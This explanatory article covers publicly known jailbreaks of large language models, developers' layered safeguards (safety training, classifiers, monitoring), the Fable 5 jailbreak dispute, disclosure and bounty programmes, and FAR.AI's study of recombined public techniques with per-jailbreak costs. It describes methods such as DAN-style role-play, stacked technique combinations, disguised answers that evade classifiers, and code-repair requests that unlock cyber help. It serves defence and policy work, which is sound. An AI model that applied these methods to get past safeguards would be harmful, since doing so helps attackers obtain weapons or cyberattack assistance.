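# Publicly known jailbreaks and the safety testing of AI models before release

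## What is a publicly known jailbreak?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with nearly any task that people can describe in words, including tasks their developers want to prevent, such as cyberattacks and making chemical or biological weapons. Developers therefore use safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, automatic filters, limits on who may use it, and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and obtains output they are meant to block. It is publicly known if anyone can find its text or the idea behind it in papers, code repositories, forums or social media. A new model's first users can try any jailbreak that is already public, so developers have good reason to test the model against those jailbreaks before release.

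People have shared jailbreaks publicly for about as long as ChatGPT has existed. In December 2022 a college student posted a prompt on Reddit called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which told the chatbot to act as an AI without rules. The student told Business Insider that the prompt took about an hour to write. Other users rewrote it into 2023, and Vice reported that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, kept making the new versions ineffective.

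Today's attacks still use role-play, but a prompt like DAN had to get past little more than the model's own training. Leading developers now run separate AI systems beside the model to catch what the training misses, and attackers often combine several known techniques into one composed jailbreak. Jailbreaks can also have more serious consequences now. On June 12, 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it because of a reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone until July 1.

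### What happens to a harmful request

Suppose somebody with an ordinary account asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Anthropic lists this among the requests it always intends to block, and describes four layers of safeguards: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Access controls determine which model the person can use. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Ordinary users get Fable 5, which will usually refuse a plain request for ransomware because its safety training taught it to decline such requests.

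If the user has disguised the request well enough that the model starts to comply, the next obstacle is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that looks for harmful content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one design with two stages. A detector that uses very little compute screens every exchange by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic's earlier design evaluated the two separately, so attackers got the model to disguise its answers to look harmless without the question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, describes similar classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. When a classifier blocks a request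 to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Monitoring detects misuse after it has happened. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across many conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Monitoring can lead to action against an account. OpenAI uses both automated and human review to decide on that action, and considers how severe the activity was and whether the user has done it before, SC Media reported. It has banned accounts that it linked to state-sponsored hacking groups.

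A jailbreak can get past a model's safety training, its classifiers, or both. Only a jailbreak that gets past both is likely to produce ransomware. When Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without them and 4.4% of the time against a model with them, so the classifiers stopped most of the prompts that had got past the safety training.

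This makes some published figures easy to misread. OpenAI's system card reports a jailbreak test that OpenAI ran on the model without the full set of production safeguards, so the result describes only one layer of protection. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, had refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 91.5% for its successor Astra. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers for the non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and found none that worked reliably on Sol in any of five dangerous domains. The two tests used different attacks and different measures of success, so their results can't be compared directly, but the difference is consistent with the classifiers stopping much of what the model lets through.

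An answer that gets past every layer may still be poor, because the convoluted prompts that evade a classifier can also confuse the model. Under some jailbreaks, performance on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks reduced performance much less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Monitoring and action against accounts come too late to block a first answer, but they matter because serious harm generally takes many steps, and an attacker who loses the account halfway has to start again.

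### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information through a long process, which is different from getting a model to say something toxic once. Davies's colleagues at the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that, according to The Decoder, worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps.

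Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ on how often it must succeed. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer, exceeds 75% in at least one domain. Anthropic sets no threshold and requires only that the jailbreak unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. A method that works on 80% of harmful requests would be universal under Timm and colleagues' definition but might not be under Anthropic's, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little unless the definition is given.

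Anthropic also defines a milder category, the minor jailbreak. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets a model to answer only requests in this margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak gets it to produce something Anthropic actually wants to prevent. Anthropic expects any model to have many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and says that probably no developer can achieve perfect resistance.

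### Why people disagree about what counts

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of the model apparently discussing explosives, chemistry and hacking. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that the model had been jailbroken, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that users had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that there had been a jailbreak. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not beaten the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

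The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, defines a jailbreak as input that a user intends to circumvent safety constraints. This definition sets no minimum level of real-world harm and, read literally, would include failed attempts. The consortium's test, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), is more exact. Testers send a plain hazardous request, then the same request reworked with an attack technique, and check whether the system's safety behaviour gets worse. In June, Anthropic's spokesperson gave a much stricter definition, saying that a true jailbreak had to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

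By the end of that month Anthropic itself was using the word "jailbreak" more broadly. *Redeploying Fable 5* defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it classes the Fable 5 cases reported up to then as "minor" jailbreaks. Microsoft's definition is similar. According to Kumari's summary in *Explained*, Microsoft counts any technique that makes safeguards fail as a jailbreak and judges the severity of an incident by its consequences. This broader usage seems better because two parties can check whether a prompt got past a safeguard, then argue separately about how much it matters.

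The report that alarmed the US government came from Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not dispute the outputs, but replied that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, so an attacker would gain nothing new.

Self-interest also influences such judgements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and that a company that likes to advertise how well its model withstood testing has a motive to grade low. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they are parties to the dispute. People who publish jailbreaks can also have their own motives, such as getting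 attention.

Another reason a system card and social media can seem to describe two different models is that developers concentrate their defences on a few domains. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A screenshot of a jailbreak for one of those other requests is genuine, but it is very weak evidence of how hard the model is to jailbreak for biological misuse.

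### Four degrees of public knowledge

"Public" is also a matter of degree. A jailbreak can be posted on a forum where anyone can copy it, or it can exist only in a confidential report, and it is useful to distinguish two levels in between.

| Degree | What outsiders can find | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published prompt | The exact text | Copy it |
| 2. Published idea | An account of how the method works | Write a new prompt around the idea |
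| 3. Easy to rediscover | Nothing about this method | Hit on it by ordinary trial and error or a cheap automated search |
| 4. Confidential | Nothing; only the finder and the developer know it | Repeat long specialist work, or obtain a leak |

The DAN texts were typical of published prompts, which developers patch once they circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they built new prompts around the underlying ideas. They took most of their 67 building blocks from papers, code repositories and online communities. Because attackers can reuse a published idea in new prompts, it can stay useful to them long after the original prompt has stopped working.

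The same study shows that the lack of a published method gives a model little protection, because an attacker can find a working jailbreak without reading about it. The study's software combined the building blocks at random and found universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58 each.

Confidential jailbreaks come largely from professional testers and from bounty programmes, in which developers pay outsiders for reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounty programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. A jailbreak that one company has already fixed can therefore be unknown to another.

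Anthropic's July 2026 draft severity scale includes discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. It gives the top mark both to published jailbreaks and to those so easy to find that they might as well be public. A draft released in November by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise reserves its top mark for techniques that anyone can look up, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It may be sensible to treat the first three degrees nearly alike when rating danger, but they differ a good deal for testing. A tester can collect and rerun published prompts, but has to write new prompts from a published idea and search for jailbreaks that are easy to rediscover. The tester can't get confidential jailbreaks unless somebody shares them.

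How public a jailbreak is can also change suddenly. The government learned of the method in the Fable 5 affair from a private report. Anthropic then said publicly on June 12 that, as the company understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. That made the idea public, whether or not the exact prompts were.

### From training to launch

Large developers follow roughly the same sequence before releasing a model, and testing against known jailbreaks has to fit into it. The company trains the model, including its safety training, and builds classifiers and other safeguards around it. Its staff and outside testers then red-team the system, which means they attack it as an adversary would. Finally, senior people decide whether to release it. In practice, building and testing overlap, because the company repairs the safeguards after each successful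 attack.

For Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. Its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours on red-teaming. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and also used human testers inside and outside the company. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

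People keep finding jailbreaks after a model is released, and developers keep fixing them. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the method in the Amazon report before Fable 5 became available again.

A fix made just before release can leave outside testers without a final version to check. For example, the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards. The institute could not establish how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

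## How do developers learn which jailbreaks are in circulation?

A developer has to compile its own list of the jailbreaks that currently work on its models, because no public list exists. It draws on public posts, reports by outsiders, its own users' conversations, competitors and government testers, and each source lacks some jailbreaks that another includes.

### Papers, forums and catalogues

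Developers can collect any jailbreak that has been published. A paper or code repository usually explains a method well enough for a tester to rebuild it, though a paper can come out months after the method's discovery. Forums and social media are faster but less reliable, since a post may be just a screenshot without the prompt or the model version. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, which covered the dispute over Pliny the Liberator's posts, noted that neither side in such disputes tends to offer much reproducible evidence. It added that AI has no established process for these claims comparable to CVE, the public numbering system for software flaws. A developer therefore has to reproduce a posted jailbreak to know whether anything needs fixing, while attackers can read the same post.

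Some jailbreaks end up on social media because the people who found them didn't know where else to report them. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Several outside organisations keep catalogues that cover many companies' models. Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN takes reports about any AI system and counts the jailbreaks that still work. Databases such as the AI Incident Database also take reports about any system. Developers can use these catalogues to learn about a technique that has so far been tried only on a competitor's model.

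But the reports often lack details a developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and where the user was. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software flaws, ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to. The people who receive reports said that knowing whether a flaw is public or about to be is critical for deciding what to fix first.

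### Bounties and open programmes

Paid bounties bring in fewer but better reports. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. They also get free access to the company's latest model and classifiers, so the methods they report have already been tried on the current system. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company turned its temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July 2026 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

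Both bounties cover only biology and are designed for universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one may earn nothing. One of Anthropic's stated aims is to give people a central channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks, but it pays for novel ones, so someone who spots a jailbreak on a forum has little reason to apply. OpenAI's public programme for safety flaws, which opened in March 2026, accepts cases such as an AI agent that an attacker's text can hijack, but it excludes jailbreaks.

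OpenAI also pays more for conventional security flaws. An exceptional one can earn a base reward of $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall Anthropic's warning that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market.

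Open programmes pay nothing, but more people can take part. After the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic launched a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected developers. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. The programme's main limitation is that it covers only one model and one kind of harm.

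Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone can report a universal jailbreak for biology. It mentions no reward and no deadline for a reply.

### The developer's own traffic

Some jailbreaks circulate only in private. The armed group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, and techniques taught that way may never appear on a forum or in a bounty submission. A developer can still see such a technique when somebody uses it on its model.

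Monitoring traffic for jailbreaks is one reason Anthropic retains Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so the company has to store conversations before it can connect them. Anthropic accepted that it would lose some goodwill with customers over the policy. Only traffic shows what attackers actually do, but staff will mostly look at what automated monitoring flags, and a jailbreak disguised well enough to get past the classifiers may also get past the monitoring.

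Anthropic has since given up part of this view. On September 1, 2026, the day Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5.1, the company announced that business customers will be able to store the monitoring data in cloud accounts they control. Anthropic's automated systems will still scan the data for signs of serious misuse, but the alerts will go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to look at the conversations. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

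Banks and other regulated firms had good reasons to ask for this, but it probably means Anthropic will learn less. If a thief uses a company's stolen login to run a new jailbreak, the company's security staff will get the alert, and the announcement mentions no duty to pass the prompt on to Anthropic.

### Other companies and governments

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so competitors' findings are valuable. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. By February 2026 members had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. These exchanges may be a tester's richest source, because they can include confidential jailbreaks that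 another company has already reproduced.

It is hard to tell how much the arrangement achieves. Sharing is voluntary and confidential, and the update gives no figures for how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how quickly. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although outsiders wouldn't necessarily see a confidential exchange. Membership is also small. In testimony in June 2026, the Forum's executive director named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not among them. The Forum planned a pilot with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models. In a May issue brief, it discussed voluntary briefings to governments and called for clearer legal protections for companies that share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

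Government testers often see more of a system than other outsiders do. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it versions of the models without the usual refusals and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors them. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and that OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker impersonate a user under some conditions. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but they were partly conventional software flaws, so jailbreaks may not usually be fixed as quickly.

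This channel works only where a company cooperates. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Governments can also learn about a jailbreak from other sources, as the US government did with the Amazon researchers' method. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.

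### Why outside researchers are dissatisfied

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that people who find jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. Their first complaint is about non-disclosure agreements. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions for as long as it likes. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

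Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is sensible while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but they object that the agreements have no end date and no exception for telling governments. Such terms may also deter skilled people. Many commenters on the forum Hacker News criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the subject matched their interests but that signing the agreement was a lot to ask.

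Their second complaint is that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta accept reports of traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account, but not of problems with a model's output. The gap extends beyond the largest companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

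SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and enclosed screenshots containing redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may encourage such silence, because plaintiffs could later use a company's record of a danger as evidence. They have no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason.

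Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried the tools and found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but get no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. Users can also explain on a separate legal form why the content is unlawful, but Google doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option has a place for users to describe how they got the answer.

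Jailbreaks seem to vary in how long they take to fix. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon researchers' method in less than three weeks, which supports the critics. But Anthropic's draft severity scale supports Google's view, because it also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. The critics have the better argument about the reporting tools, because a company that needs months to fix a weakness has even more reason to want an exact description of it early.

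The third complaint, that developers grade severity themselves, has weakened somewhat since August. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework is meant to apply across companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026. A shared scale makes grades easier to compare, but developers still have a motive to grade low if they apply it to their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and requiring a company's leadership to sign off whenever the company overrules that expert.

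They overstate one point when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons safely and directly. Anthropic has had an open form for universal biology jailbreaks since at least March 2026, though it doesn't cover the other kinds of weapon or other companies' models.

### Coordinated disclosure and the proposed clearing house

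Software companies and researchers had similar arguments decades ago and compromised on coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, and the company gets a limited period to fix it before the finder may publish. When a flaw affects several companies, the CERT Coordination Center, founded in 1988 and based at Carnegie Mellon University, can notify them all, help arrange the fixes and publish an advisory afterwards.

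AI developers follow these norms when the flaw is in software. Anthropic says its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software has included a 90-day disclosure deadline, which still applies to anything it reports before January 2027. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 that earn at least $10,000 in its main security bounty, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. Neither rule covers jailbreaks that people report to these companies about their models.

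Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do for jailbreaks what the CERT Coordination Center does for software. It would accept reports year-round, check who is submitting them, and grade them on a single scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from the developers' contributions, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already called for a central body to coordinate disclosure.

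Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 that turns one report of an AI flaw into a file that many organisations' systems can read. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept reports involving such material and redirects them to the proper authorities. Six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The tool then suggests recipients, and the reporter decides who gets the file. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

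One possible recipient of a FLARE-AI report is the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts can review the report, contact other affected companies and issue a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its makers have tested the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't make a company act on the reports it forwards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute favour public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, but they advise organisations to set up processes for handling the reports first, according to Professional Security.

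### Where the analogy with software fails

Developers can usually remove a software flaw by patching particular code, but jailbreaks rarely have such a definite fix. The evaluation group Transluce takes account of this in deciding when to warn a developer before publishing. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves treatment close to the software norms for flaws that are clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, that could soon help somebody do concrete harm, and that have a feasible technical fix. It puts universal jailbreaks in this group, but treats most other weaknesses in safeguards as flaws in behaviour. Even a very good repair may only lower the odds that a jailbreak works. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases.

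It is also harder to work out which models a jailbreak affects. If a flaw lies in a shared software library, a company can check whether its products contain that library. But two language models can have the same weakness without sharing code, and the only way to find out is to try the jailbreak on both. For this reason, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs.

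The danger of a jailbreak also depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. A clearing house would therefore have to regrade old reports as ordinary tools improve.

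Publication is probably the hardest problem. Once a software company issues a patch, its customers can install it, but a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on other models, including those that anyone can download and run privately, which no developer can repair. This is a better argument for long secrecy than Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. But a general description can be enough to reveal the idea behind a jailbreak. For some jailbreaks, a clearing house might have to publish only how severe they are and how long they took to fix.

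### An example of a tracking record

Reports arrive through many channels, and they are useful for testing only if someone can find them when the next model is nearly ready. The record below illustrates how a developer might store one. Its facts come from Anthropic's public statements about the Fable 5 case, but the layout and the planned test are invented, and the company's real records may look quite different.

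| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Idea behind the technique | A request to read code and fix its flaws leads the model to do security work that the classifiers should block |
| Where and when seen | Report by Amazon researchers, in the US government's hands by June 12, 2026; Anthropic described the idea publicly the same day |
| How public | Published idea |
| Models affected | Claude Fable 5; later models untested until somebody reruns the test |
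| Kind of harm | Cyber: finding vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrating how to exploit one |
| Severity | Minor, in Anthropic's judgement, because weaker models could do the same; regrade if the technique unlocks anything more |
| Fix | New safety classifier, in place when Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026 |
| Test before each release | Run the original prompts and newly written variants on the complete system; run harmless code-repair requests alongside them; compare both results with the previous release |

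The record starts with the idea behind the jailbreak because exact prompts go out of date quickly. If the same idea turns up in a bounty report or on a forum, staff can add the new sighting to the existing record and, if necessary, update how public it is. The last row matters most when a new model arrives. Fable 5.1 came out two months after the fix, and with a record like this, its testers would have known to check that the fix still worked.

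A developer's collection of known jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker. Longpre and colleagues warn that gathering flaw reports in one place creates a target, and the same applies inside a company. A developer could let everyone who works on safeguards read the records but keep the working prompts in a separate store that only a few testers can open.

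## Do public jailbreaks still work on new models?

Records of old jailbreaks are useful only if the jailbreaks still work on new models. Many do, but how many depends heavily on the model. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tried the same combinations of mostly public techniques on four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two.

Within about a day of OpenAI launching GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the security firms NeuralTrust and SPLX each announced that they had jailbroken it, SecurityWeek reported. NeuralTrust had combined storytelling with a multi-message method it had published in June, so at least one known idea still worked on the new model. SPLX found that the older GPT-4o resisted attacks better than GPT-5 in its tests. Both firms sell AI security services, and a few successes don't show what share of known techniques still works.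 To measure that, testers have to try many techniques and count the failures too.

### Recombining public techniques

Timm and colleagues ran FAR.AI's test in two rounds, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026. Of their 67 building blocks, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example inside a role-play. The others strengthen or disguise the request: 21 add context such as a persona, 17 change the form of the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages written in advance. Each attack could use at most one change of form, because stacking several tends to make prompts the model can't read.

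These rules still allow more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring blocks that tend to work.

The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose content is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical but have a plainly harmful aim.

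Running every attack on every request for four models would have meant more than two million attempts, so the team filtered the attacks in three stages:

1. Each combination faced 8 requests per domain, and went forward in that domain if it worked on at least 4.
2. It then faced 24 new requests from the domain and again had to work on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72. A combination counted as universal for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75%.

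An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer on whether it was helpful, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three. The team compared these grades with human labels on 600 answers and found that the model had counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to get a measured success rate of 75%. The counts below therefore probably understate the number of universal jailbreaks.

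| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Although the expert had not tuned the combinations to any particular model, 77% of them were universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 46% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise mostly strengthened attacks where random search had already found weaknesses. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the expert's success rates and those from random search had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

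FAR.AI's blog post about the study, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But the full report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the jailbreaks that random search found tended to work in only one domain.

The study's attacks didn't adapt to a model's answers, and they used ordinary chat rather than agents that act over many steps. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and Sol is therefore good evidence that they resist this set of attacks, but much weaker evidence that they would resist a determined attacker. The team treated these two models differently by first screening them at a medium reasoning level, which should have made them easier to jailbreak,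 since models are generally more vulnerable when they reason less.

### How FAR.AI computed the costs

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost in the table is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that the team spent roughly $3,700 in total on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini.

An average of this kind can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Also, ten jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other really amount to one weakness. In Appendix B of their report, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what an attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests, about the number needed to tell a method that works 85% of the time from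 one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-copies

If one combination in ten passes the first screen, the attacker makes 8 attempts with every combination and 95 more with each one that passes, an average of 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal, the attacker must test 50 on average to find one, which costs about $88 at ten cents an attempt. The correction raises this figure when the successful combinations share most of their building blocks, because a single weakness is harder to find by chance than several separate ones.

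Based on the study's real data, finding a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. Attackers who skip the cheap screen and test every combination in full would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

The two methods can identify different domains as a model's weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, the lowest in any domain. But on the Appendix B estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok had universal jailbreaks. This may be because the estimate discounts near-copies and combinations that only just pass.

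The team found no working jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol, so it could not calculate the cost per jailbreak by dividing by the number found. It instead used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, for example, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. Multiplying such a minimum by the cost of testing each combination gives the bound of $14,200.

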